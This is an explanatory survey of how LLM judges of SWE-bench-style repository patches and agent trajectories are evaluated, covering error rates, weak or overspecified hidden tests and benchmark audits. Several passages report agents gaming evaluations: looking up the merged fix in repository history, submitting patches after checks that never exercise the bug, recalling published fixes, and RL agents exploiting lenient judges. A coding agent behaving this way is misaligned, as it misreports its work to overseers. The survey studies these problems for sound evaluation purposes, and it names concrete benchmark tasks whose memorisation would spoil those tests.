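# Judging repository-level patches and software-agent trajectories: how the judges are tested

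## What is judged, and what the verdict is used for

Coding agents are language models that change software largely on their own. A program around the model, called the scaffold, lets it read files, run commands and submit its work. The model submits a patch, which is a set of edits to a repository, where a project keeps its code and the history of that code. Benchmarks use tests to check whether the patch is correct. Increasingly, a second model gives the verdict, and a model or agent in that role is called a judge.

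*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of model judges in software engineering and defines such judges in general terms. A judge takes an item to evaluate, a criterion such as correctness or readability, and sometimes a reference solution. It returns a score, a ranking or a choice, with or without an explanation, and may evaluate one candidate, a pair or a longer list at a time. Of these studies, 27 dealt with generated code and only five with patches, so there was still little research on patch judges in August 2025.

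### One task, from issue to verdict

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the usual format for tasks of this kind. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (changes that contributors propose to a project) from 12 popular Python repositories. They selected those that the developers had merged, that resolved an issue (a written bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

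One of these, astropy-14365, illustrates the parts. Astropy is a Python library for astronomers that can read QDP files, a plain-text format for tables. According to the issue text, the reader accepts commands only in capitals, although QDP ignores case and people often write the files by hand. A file that begins with "read serr 1 2" stops astropy with the error "Unrecognized QDP line". The issue includes a two-line file that reproduces the crash.

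The task also fixes the repository at its base commit, the version to which the developers applied their own change. For astropy tasks, this snapshot averages 1,811 files and about 804,000 lines. The agent receives the issue text and the snapshot. It does not see the tests used to grade its patch, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains.

The agent then works in steps. At each step it produces reasoning and a command, and the environment returns an output, such as the contents of a file or an error message. The run ends when the agent submits its patch or reaches a step limit. The trajectory is the full record of the run. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sequence that opens with the issue and then alternates between the agent's actions and the resulting outputs, up to the final action.

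*Maco-RL* (2026) shows two runs on the astropy task, one from early in an agent's training and one from late. In the early run, the agent made only the command pattern case-insensitive and ran the project's eight existing QDP tests, which all passed. In the late run, its edits also covered the pattern that classifies each line and "NO", the marker for a missing value, and it tested edge cases. The late run's patch passed all nine hidden tests.

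The nine tests come from the test files the developers changed in their pull request. One of them fails on the snapshot and must pass once the patch is in place (a fail-to-pass test). The other eight already pass and must keep passing (pass-to-pass tests). To grade a candidate patch, the benchmark software restores the snapshot, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The reference patch, the change the developers merged, alters two lines. One alteration makes the line pattern ignore case, and the other does the same for "NO", a marker that does not appear in the issue text.

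Jimenez and colleagues also show a failed patch by Claude 2, a 2023 model. The patch changed the capitals in the command pattern to lower case, so that "read serr" matched and "READ SERR" no longer did. It failed the fail-to-pass test and broke existing tests.

The rule for counting a task as resolved allows no partial credit. Let *F* be the set of fail-to-pass tests, *P* the set of pass-to-pass tests, and *C′* the repository after the patch *p*. Let *V(C′, u)* equal 1 if test *u* passes on *C′* and 0 if it does not. In the notation of Song and colleagues, lightly adapted:

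$$\text{Resolved}(p) = \mathbb{1}\left[\sum_{u \in F \cup P} V(C', u) = |F \cup P|\right]$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise. For astropy-14365, the sum must reach nine. A test missing from the output counts as failed, and a patch that fails to apply scores zero.

Very different patches therefore share the label "not resolved". Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 patches written by Claude 2 and counted 110 as resolved. Another 26 passed every fail-to-pass test but broke something that had worked before, and a further 471 neither fixed nor broke anything. A judge probably needs little skill to reject most of the 471, but to reject the 26 it must notice damage elsewhere in the project.

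Later benchmarks kept the format. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers screened for OpenAI. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* applies the same two conditions to 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories.

### Three objects of judgement

A run leaves behind a patch and a trajectory, and a judge's verdict can concern either of them.

The simplest thing to judge is whether the final patch resolves the issue without breaking anything else. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that receives the issue, the reference patch and the candidate patch, searches the repository for evidence, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The score does not depend on how the agent arrived at the patch. Because the verifier needs a reference patch, it cannot be used on a new issue that developers have not fixed yet.

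A judge may also use the trajectory as extra evidence to answer the same question about the patch. In the early astropy run, for instance, the log contains eight passes, but from tests that predate the fix and do not exercise lower-case commands. They are evidence that the patch broke nothing, but not that it solved the problem. Logs can also help fill gaps in a bug report. *TrajSpec*, the method in *Bug Report Specification Refinement with Trajectory Guidance for Automated Program Repair* (2026), does this using the code inspections and reasoning in an unverified run. For astropy-14365, the refined report adds the requirement about "NO".

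The third possibility is to judge the trajectory for how the agent worked, regardless of how the patch turned out. A bad run can produce a good patch. Song and colleagues disabled two commands that display a repository's history because an agent could use them to look up the real solution, and a copied patch would pass every hidden test. A failed run can also consist mostly of sound work. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tries to find the step where such a run went wrong. For one failed run on a task from Django, a web framework, its method pointed to step 35, while the answers it collected for comparison ranged from step 13 to step 56.

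These objects need different reference labels, which are the answers used to score the judge. Hidden tests can supply the label for a patch, and the same label works when the judge reads the trajectory as evidence about the patch. The tests don't measure whether the agent worked well.

### Why tests do not settle the matter

The most immediate reason to want a judge, even when hidden tests decide whether a task is resolved, is that running the tests takes a lot of labor and computing resources. A project's tests need an environment with the right versions of its dependencies, usually a Docker image, which is a packaged system that runs the same way on any machine. Somebody must also find the relevant tests and write the script that runs them and the program that reads the results. In the original SWE-bench work, the step of installing each project and running its tests removed about half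 of the candidate tasks. Scale Labs had professional engineers build the environments for its benchmark. Song and colleagues needed roughly 13,000 Docker images for their training data and had to spread them over several machines.

For many repositories, no amount of setup makes it possible to check a patch properly by running tests. Zeng and colleagues point to private, corporate and legacy code that has no reproducible environment or no adequate tests.

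Even well-tested projects lack hidden tests for a new issue. Benchmarks have them because developers already fixed the issue, wrote tests for the fix and merged both, and the benchmark then withheld them from the agent. A project's existing tests can still show whether a patch breaks old behaviour, but there are no fail-to-pass tests to check whether it fixes the new issue. The agent can write its own tests, but they depend on the same reading of the issue as its patch.

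Tests also miss things that a reviewer would care about. Jimenez and colleagues found that code from models was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than code written by people. In one example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude 2 passed all the tests by adding a new conversion function, though an existing function already had an option that did the same thing. In another example, from the web library requests, a patch used a general Python function instead of the project's own helper, and Jimenez and colleagues doubted that a human reviewer would like it.

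Human reviewers could catch all this, but He et al. cite a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, specialised knowledge and money it requires. A model judge is cheaper than either alternative, but how much accuracy it loses has to be measured.

### Two kinds of error

A judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict can err by accepting a patch with a negative reference label (a false acceptance) or by rejecting one with a positive label (a false rejection). The table shows the four possible outcomes, with invented counts for 400 patches.

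| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive reference label (100 patches)** | Correct acceptance: 90 | False rejection: 10 |
| **Negative reference label (300 patches)** | False acceptance: 30 | Correct rejection: 270 |

Each error rate uses its own row total as the denominator. The false acceptance rate is 30 out of 300 bad patches, or 10%, and the false rejection rate is 10 out of 100 good patches, also 10%. The share of accepted patches that are wrong is higher, at 30 out of 120, or 25%, because the judge saw three times as many bad patches as good ones.

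Both errors are measured against the label, and the hidden tests that determine it have gaps. *SWE-ABS* (2026) constructs near-miss patches to expose these gaps, such as an astropy patch that handles "NO" and "no" but not "No".

Many judges return a score, and the user sets the threshold for acceptance. A higher threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. The right threshold depends on what the verdict is used for.

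### What the verdict decides

When a judge is used to score agents, false acceptances raise the score and false rejections lower it, so the two errors partly cancel. The judge in the table would accept 30% of the patches (120 of 400) when 25% are correct. A weak agent's score comes out too high because most of its patches are wrong and false acceptances outnumber false rejections, while a strong agent's score comes out too low. The direction of the error can change quickly as agents improve. OpenAI reports that frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro within eight months. A judge that wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect patches and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones would have reported about 28.6% and 74.2%, understating the improvement by a fifth.

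When a judge chooses among several candidate patches for the same task, rejecting a correct patch does little harm as long as another correct one remains, but ranking a wrong patch first is a serious error. Song and colleagues had their agent attempt each task in SWE-bench Verified eight times, then picked one attempt using a model that simulates test feedback without running any code. The resolve rate rose from 61.4% for a single attempt to 70.8%. At least one of the eight attempts was correct in 76.2% of tasks, so the selection captured a little under two thirds of the possible gain. The choice of verifier also matters. In *SWE-RM* (2025), selecting among 32 candidates from one coding model gave a resolve rate of 74.6% with an execution-free verifier and 67.6% with a rival that ran code.

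False rejections also matter less when filtering training data, provided that runs are plentiful. Rejecting a good run wastes one example, whereas accepting a bad run trains the next model to imitate it. Zeng and colleagues tested filtering on a pool of 16,000 runs. Training on the whole pool left their model at 41.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, the same score as before training. Training on the 4,000 runs that their verifier ranked highest raised the score to 47.7%. Training on a random 4,000 raised it to 44.3%, so only about half of the gain came from the verifier's ranking. False rejections are more serious if they are concentrated in one type of run, such as unusual but valid solutions, because the new model is then never trained on that type.

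In reinforcement learning the verdict is the reward, and false acceptance is more dangerous than in any of the uses described so far. Training pushes the agent towards whatever earns a high score, so if the judge reliably accepts some kind of wrong patch, the agent will produce more of them. Zeng and colleagues had the agent attempt each issue several times and rewarded each attempt by how far its score was above the group's average. With this method, leniency does no harm if it raises the scores of all attempts at an issue equally, because the increase cancels out. But a wrong patch that scores above a right one still gets the larger reward.

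Their results fit that account, though the margins are small. They compared two execution-free verifiers by AUC, the chance that a verifier scores a random correct patch above a random incorrect one. On SWE-bench Verified, their verifier had an AUC of 81.0% and the earlier DeepSWE Verifier had 66.7%. The agent's resolve rate on the benchmark stayed at 60.6% with the DeepSWE Verifier as the reward, but reached 62.0% with their verifier and 62.4% with real test execution. The 1.4-point difference between the two verifiers is seven tasks out of 500, which could be chance, but the three rewards ranked in the same order on two other benchmarks.

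The last use of a verdict is to decide whether to merge a patch and ship it to users. A false acceptance puts a defect into working software, and no later selection or averaging reduces its effect. A false rejection usually means that a developer spends time looking at a good patch or the agent has to try again. Avoiding false acceptances is therefore more important in most projects, and the limit on them should be stricter for a payment system than for an internal script. False rejections can matter more when delay is harmful, as with a fix for a security hole that attackers are already using.

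## Why a repository patch is harder to judge than a short function

A judge of a short function sees nearly everything that matters. In HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python problems, the judge is given the complete code and a description of what the function should do, and the task requires little knowledge beyond Python. A patch shows only the changed part of a large program, and its effect depends on the rest. This and other differences between patches and functions can lead a judge to accept incorrect patches and reject correct ones.

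### Code outside the diff

People usually read a patch as a diff, which lists the removed and added lines with a few unchanged lines around them. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) describes a case from Django in which the changed line looks correct but the patch is wrong.

The task, django-13670, concerns a method named `y` in the file `dateformat.py`. The method returns the last two digits of a date's year, and it went wrong for years before 1000. Two patches gave it a new return line. Patch 1 calls a function named `format`:

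```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

Patch 2 relies on arithmetic instead:

```python
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

An agent had to say whether two patches would produce the same test results, and it worked through the year 476. For Patch 1, it reasoned that Python's built-in `format` function turns 476 into "0476", whose last two characters are "76". Patch 2 divides 476 by 100 and prints the remainder, 76, with two digits. Both lines seem to return "76", so the agent answered that the test results would be the same.

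However, `dateformat.py` defines its own `format` function at line 340. Python looks for a name in the current function, then in the module, then among the built-in functions, so the call in Patch 1 reaches Django's `format`, which expects a date and a pattern for displaying it. It treats the number 476 as a date and "04d" as a date pattern, in which "d" stands for the day of the month. An integer has no day, so Python raises an AttributeError. The test for years before 1000 fails with Patch 1 and passes with Patch 2. Patch 1 would crash in the same way for every other year, so it also breaks dates that Django used to format correctly.

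Patch 1 would work in most other Python files. The problem isn't visible in the line itself, and a judge who knows Python well may be more confident that the patch is right. Access to the repository does not help unless the judge uses it to check the name. The agent found the second `format` only when its prompt required it to trace each call to a definition.

A fault can also lie in a file the patch doesn't change. In another of Ugare and Chandra's cases, django-13195, one of two patches left out a change to the session middleware, the code that handles user sessions around each web request, so session tests would fail. A judge has to work out that a change is missing, because the diff contains no faulty line.

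Sometimes a patch relies on code that does not exist. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 212 small tasks from eight open-source C projects. For jansson, a JSON library, one task was to add a function that returns the number of elements in an object. GPT-4o and Ministral3 called a function named `hashtable_size`, and Qwen3-Coder read a field named `entries`. Both names are plausible, but jansson declares neither, so none of the three versions compiled. A compiler finds this mistake at once, whereas an execution-free judge has to search the project for each unfamiliar name.

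### Many patches can be right

Developers can often fix a repository issue in several places, for example where a bad value arises or where the program later uses it, so two correct patches may have no changed lines in common. A short function also has many correct versions, but they all have the same name, take the same inputs and go in the same place.

This limits what a judge can learn by comparing a candidate patch with the reference patch. Ugare and Chandra tested the simplest such comparison on 200 patches by one agent, half of them correct. They used difflib, a Python module that scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1, and counted a patch as correct if its score against the reference patch exceeded a threshold. The best threshold, 0.4, gave an accuracy of 73%, compared with 50% for guessing, so similarity to the reference patch is some evidence of correctness. The accuracy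 would probably be lower on new patches, because Ugare and Chandra chose the threshold using the same 200.

Similar patches can also differ in whether they work. To build a harder test, Ugare and Chandra collected pairs of patches that different agents had written for the same bug. They selected pairs that a model rated at least 7 out of 10 for similarity, but in which only one patch resolved the task. These pairs form part of a 170-pair test set.

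A judge can also treat one acceptable solution as the only one. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines programs that models write to check agents' solutions. For the task django-11734, one of these programs restricted which files a patch could edit, although nothing in the task justified this. The model that wrote the program tested and repaired it until it passed a good patch and failed a bad one. But the good patch edited `query.py`, which the program allowed, and the model never tried a patch to an `__init__.py` file. More good patches to `query.py` would not have exposed the mistake. Neither would bad patches, because a program can reject a bad patch for the wrong reason and still appear to work. Detecting this kind of false rejection requires correct patches that differ from one another, and the reference patch supplies only one.

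### Requirements that the issue text leaves out

Issues are usually written by and for people who know the project, and they leave out much of what those people take for granted. The astropy issue from the previous section does not mention the marker "NO", but a hidden test requires the lower-case form to work. A judge who reads only the issue has no particular reason to reject a patch that does not handle the lower-case form.

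The written description can even contradict the code that the developers merged. According to the jansson task's description, the new function returns 0 if its input is not a JSON object. All three models followed the description, but the merged function returns −1. Its return type is an unsigned integer, which can't be negative, so C converts the −1 to the largest value the type can hold. A judge who goes by the description would prefer 0. One who treats the merged code as the standard would count 0 as an error, but would not obviously be right to do so.

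Issues also rarely state how much else a patch may change. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), a model judge disagreed with the consensus of human raters on 25 of 115 patches. Nine of the disagreements were over changes that went beyond the core issue, and in another ten the judge overlooked or misapplied a requirement in its written criteria. Writing the requirements down removes some of the difficulty, but the judge must still apply each one to the patch.

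### Versions and configuration

The same patch can be right in one environment and wrong in another. Python added the string method `removeprefix` in version 3.9, so a patch that calls it raises an error on version 3.8, and a judge needs to know which versions the project supports. Libraries make judging harder still, because a project often accepts a range of library versions and the library code is usually outside the repository. Ugare and Chandra found that their most accurate judge made some of its mistakes by guessing what a library function does from its name. They had not installed the dependencies, so the judge had no source code to read.

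A configuration bug can cause a failure in a different part of the code. One Java bug in the same study, Csv_12, causes a test to fail when it calls a parser for comma-separated files. The bug is in `withHeader`, a method of the class that configures the file format, and the model consistently overlooked that class. The model was asked to locate the bug, not to judge a patch, but a judge of a proposed fix would also have to connect the parser to its configuration.

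### Wrong patches that passed the agent's own tests

Running the new method once would have exposed the mistake in the first Django patch. Agents often run their code before submitting it, which should remove many such errors. The wrong patches that remain then tend to have faults that the agent's tests did not reach.

In *EGSS*, Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026) counted how often an agent tests its own patch and still gets it wrong. They examined the runs of an agent based on Kimi-K2-Instruct on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In 440 runs, the agent wrote tests, ran them and revised its patch in response, and in 157 of these (35.7%) the final patch was still wrong. They also report that the model resolved 63.2% of the tasks, which leaves 184 failures. If that figure describes the same runs, about 85% of the wrong patches came from runs in which the agent had tested its own work.

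How often agents write their own tests depends on the model. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied six models on the same 500 tasks with one simple scaffold. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of the tasks and MiniMax M2 on 98.6%. These counts leave out agents that only ran the project's existing tests or tried things out in short commands. Each model wrote test files at fairly similar rates on resolved and unresolved tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote them on 84.9% of the tasks it resolved and 79.7% of those it did not. When Chen and colleagues changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files, the number of resolved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A test file in the trajectory is therefore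 weak evidence that the patch is correct.

One reason is that a test can pass without exercising the bug, as in the early astropy run. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded the checks that an agent based on gpt-5.6-sol ran after its first edit, in 643 runs on 110 tasks. They repeated each check on the original buggy code, the agent's code at that moment and the developers' fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare this way, 46.0% did not distinguish the buggy code from the agent's version. In 23.8% of the runs without added feedback, the agent submitted a patch after passing only such checks.

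A wrong patch that the agent has tested itself is therefore likely to run without crashing and to handle at least the cases the agent thought of. It may also be tidy, which matters because execution-free methods sometimes respond to style rather than to what the code does, as *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) points out. Short-function benchmarks, by contrast, often contain wrong code made by inserting a bug into a correct solution, and no agent has tried to find and fix that bug through testing.

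### What judges get wrong on short functions

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that judges often rejected correct code even in short functions, which present none of these difficulties. They used more than 700 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP (a larger collection of basic Python problems) and QuixBugs (a small set of classic algorithms with known defects). Each task came in a correct and a buggy version, and five models had to say whether the code met the written requirement without running it.

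Jin and Chen tried three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for a brief explanation, and the full prompt asked for a verdict, then an explanation of any fault, then a corrected program. The table shows how the error rates changed from the shortest prompt to the full one.

| Model | False rejection, HumanEval | False rejection, MBPP | False acceptance, HumanEval |
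|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 73.2% | 35.9% → 87.9% | 2.4% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 34.1% | 34.7% → 39.6% | 8.5% → 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 36.0% | 58.5% → 62.3% | 2.4% → 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 84.1% | 74.7% → 88.2% | 17.1% → 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% → 48.8% | 60.9% → 74.3% | 6.7% → 4.9% |

Even with the shortest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct HumanEval solutions. The full prompt raised the false rejection rate for all five models on all three benchmarks. Adding only the request for an explanation had mixed effects. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose to 58.5%, while Mistral's fell to 31.1%. False acceptances were rarer in most settings, but on QuixBugs, Mistral accepted 40% of the buggy programs with the shortest prompt.

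The order of the steps in the full prompt may explain part of the effect. The model had to give its verdict before its explanation, so it could not use the explanation to reach the verdict. But the prompt had already said that a "no" would require an explanation and a repair, which may have biased the model towards finding something to repair. Among 61 GPT-4o answers in which the explanation contradicted the verdict, 93% rejected the code and then gave an explanation in its favour.

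Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections. In 48.2%, the stated reason was a logic error, often without an input that would show it. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that was not in the description, 13.2% on a supposed boundary error, such as "less than" in place of "at most", and 11.7% on a misreading of the description. Complaints about style and speed were rare. Some of the rejections may be defensible because, as Jin and Chen note, a short description can allow several behaviours and the benchmark's solution has only one of them.

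Running code reversed many of the wrong rejections. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, a filter ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on additional generated tests. It overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed. Averaged over the five models, the false rejection rate under the full prompt fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. Part of the gain comes from using the same benchmark tests that defined which solutions were correct. The gain also depends on tests that a judge of a new repository patch would not have.

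An earlier and broader study, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), also found judges of functions unreliable. Of the eight models that judged its 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, GPT-4-turbo did best but still often misjudged correctness. Most of the models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may reject correct code less often.

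### The opposite error on patches

On repository patches, the balance of errors can be reversed, with judges wrongly accepting patches at a higher rate than they wrongly reject them. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), three newer models judged patches from 35 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The models' median false acceptance rates were 40.0%, 65.7% and 66.0%, while their median false rejection rates were between 9.6% and 22.2%.

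The causes above could produce this reversal. Li's judges saw only the repository's name, the issue and the patch. If the fault lies in a function outside the diff, as in the Django example, such a judge sees nothing to object to. A judge of a short function sees the whole program but can still err by reporting a fault that isn't there.

But the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure of this. Li used GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, none of which Jin and Chen tested. The prompts also differed, and *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier research that code judges' verdicts are sensitive to the model, task format and prompt. The wrong code came from prepared collections of bugs in one study and from agents' failed attempts in the other. Li also took the labels from hidden tests, which sometimes fail a valid patch, so a few of the verdicts counted as false acceptances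 may be correct.

Running the same judge on short functions and on repository patches would help to separate these explanations, but no known study has done this, so the comparison remains indirect. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a large benchmark for judges of code with 5,352 pairs of answers, covers code generation, code repair and unit test generation, but not repository patches.

A team choosing a judge may correct for the wrong error. If it has read that judges reject too many correct short functions, it might choose a more lenient prompt or a lower threshold for acceptance. If its judge already accepts half of the wrong patches, that change would lead it to accept even more of them, which is the more serious problem. The team has to measure both error rates on patches like its own before it adjusts either.

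## Labels from tests, and where the tests are wrong

Most studies score a judge against labels from hidden tests, and these labels can be wrong. Weak tests check only part of the required behaviour, so some wrong patches pass. Overspecified tests require details the task description leaves open, so some correct patches fail. Maintainers also reject some patches that pass every test, often for reasons a test could not measure.

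### Wrong patches that pass

Seaborn is a Python library for statistical charts. The task seaborn-3010 concerns `PolyFit`, a class that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values and should cope with missing data. The hidden test blanks out whole rows, so x and y are always missing in the same places. One agent's patch removes the missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if the resulting lists differ in length. With whole rows blank, the lengths match and the patch passes. If one of seven rows is missing only its x value, six x values and seven y values remain, and the patch raises the error. The reference patch drops every row missing either value, so it handles both cases.

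*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found this fault by generating more tests. Its generator gives GPT-4o the issue, the existing tests and an outline of the repository. The model picks the three files most likely to need new tests, narrows the search to classes and functions and then to lines, and writes the tests. It repeats the last step 61 times per task, mostly at settings that make its output more varied. UTBoost then runs the new tests on the reference patch and on every agent's patch that passed the original tests. If an agent's patch and the reference patch get different results, the agent's patch is only suspicious, because the new test or even the reference patch may be wrong. Two of the researchers read each such case and agreed on whether the original tests had missed something.

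They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and in 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark. Across the two leaderboards they counted 345 wrong patches that had passed. Correcting these labels changed the rank of 24.4% of the entries on Verified and 40.9% on Lite.

Some of the faults were in the program that reads the test results. For django-13710, the log of one test runs over two lines, and the program recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Yu and colleagues found errors of this kind in the test lists of more than half the tasks. Repairing the program was enough to reveal 143 patches that had wrongly passed, so a label can be wrong even when the developers wrote a good test.

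PatchDiff, which Wang, Pradel and Liu introduced in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, also uses the reference patch as its standard. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) explains that PatchDiff generates tests that expose differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the reference. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) reports that 29.6% of the patches counted as resolved behaved differently from the reference. That figure is not an error rate for positive labels, because two correct patches can differ, for example in the wording of an error message.

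Other searches have found rates of a similar size. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a model wrote new tests for each patch that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. A new test counted only if the agent's patch failed it and the reference patch passed, and 26.8% of the patches failed at least one such test. Aggarwal and Hu report that the stronger tests of *SWE-ABS* reject about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. UTBoost's 26 weak tasks are not directly comparable with these figures, because they are a share of tasks rather than of patches. The results also depend on how thoroughly each study searched. UTBoost asked an older model for tests of the issue in general, whereas *SWE-Proof* aimed its tests at one particular patch.

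All these methods can mistake a harmless difference for an error, because the reference patch also does things that nobody asked for. *TestJack* (2026) therefore divides the reference patch's behaviour into explicit requirements, for which an auditing model can quote a clause of the task description; implicit requirements, which its author expected any reader to infer; and incidental behaviour. A second model discards tests of incidental behaviour. Two careful reviewers could still disagree about the implicit requirements.

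### Security patches that only stop the crash

Security bugs often come with a proof of concept, an input that makes the program crash. Many benchmarks count a patch as correct if the crash no longer happens and the project's existing tests still pass. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, checked how much these two tests miss. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. After an agent submitted a patch, they built the project, ran the crashing input ten times, then ran the existing tests and finally the tests the maintainers had added with their own fix.

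| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the existing tests | Passed the maintainers' new tests | Share of crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7 nearly solved the benchmark when its patches were judged only by whether they stopped the crash, but about a third of the patches that met this standard failed the maintainers' tests. The existing tests did little to distinguish the patches that failed from the rest, since almost every patch passed them.

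A bug in PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two endpoints, shows how this happens. To decide whether both endpoints were strings, the old code added up their internal type numbers, but a number and an array could give the same total as two strings. The call `range(9.9, [])` therefore made PHP read an array as a string and crash. The maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. Le and colleagues compare this fix with a more defensive patch, which raises an error where the crash occurred unless both endpoints are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests. Only the maintainers' new test exposes the error in the defensive patch, which rejects calls that combine a number and a numeric string, such as `range(9.9, '0')`, even though PHP allows them.

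A label from a test is less informative when the agent can read the test. For the 62 Go bugs, the crashing input was a short program that called the faulty function. When Claude Sonnet 4.0 could read that program, it stopped the crash for 95.2% of the bugs, up from 69.4%. The share of bugs for which its patch passed the maintainers' tests rose much less, from 41.9% to 48.4%.

The maintainers' tests are a better standard than the crash, but they reflect one group of developers' choices. Some of the 33 Opus 4.7 patches in the last column may be reasonable repairs that differ from those choices in a detail the bug report did not specify.

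### Right patches that fail

The task pylint-4551 is a clear example of an overspecified test. Pyreverse, a tool that draws class diagrams, ignored Python's type hints, and the issue is a request to show them. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a helper function that the developers added in their fix but that the issue never mentions. A patch that displays the hints correctly but has no function with that name fails every test in the file because of the import error.

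Tests can also cover work that the description omits. For sympy-18199, one merged pull request fixed three issues with a function for roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's description contains only one of these issues, but the tests check all three. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes fair hidden test cases from unfair hidden requirements. If a specification calls for JSON and CSV support, a new JSON file is a fair test, but a YAML file adds a requirement the agent could not have known about.

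Both tasks come from the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI took the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem an engineer raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced one implementation, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, the tests covered functions the description did not mention, as in the sympy task. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

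The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because flawed tests are one reason o3 kept failing the audited tasks. It amounts to 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or 16.4% of all 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after the audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter read the descriptions, tests and attempted solutions for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. The flagged tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the repository, ran tests and repeated the investigation several times before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) were found to be broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

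OpenAI also reports that the engineers' judgements about the kind of flaw, such as an overly strict test or a misleading description, overlapped with the agent-assisted ones in 74% of cases. This figure does not measure agreement on whether a task was broken. The largest difference was over weak tests, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for the agent-assisted route. The engineers formed their own opinions first but could then read the automatic analysis, so the two results are not fully independent. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

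A model can still pass a broken task. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that resolves 80.3% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests are weak. In others, the description omits a detail that the tests require, and the model may guess it, remember it or copy the published fix, as Le and colleagues saw agents do with security bugs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly call for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added it in version 4.1.

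The grading software can also reject a correct patch before it runs the relevant test. In a case from the Go web framework Fiber, an agent fixed the bug and extended an existing test. The maintainers had changed the same test, so their changes no longer applied cleanly to the file, and the software recorded a failure. Le and colleagues avoid this by restoring the original test files before they add the maintainers' tests. They found such conflicts in up to about 32% of the cases in a full run.

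### Finding overspecified tests without a panel of engineers

Aggarwal and Hu used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to look for overspecified tests, giving them only the task description and the tests. They asked each model whether the tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might write if they knew the repository but had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Each model rated the tests from 1, if they follow the description closely, to 4, if they depend on how the fix is written. Aggarwal and Hu counted a task as overspecified only if both models rated it 3 or higher.

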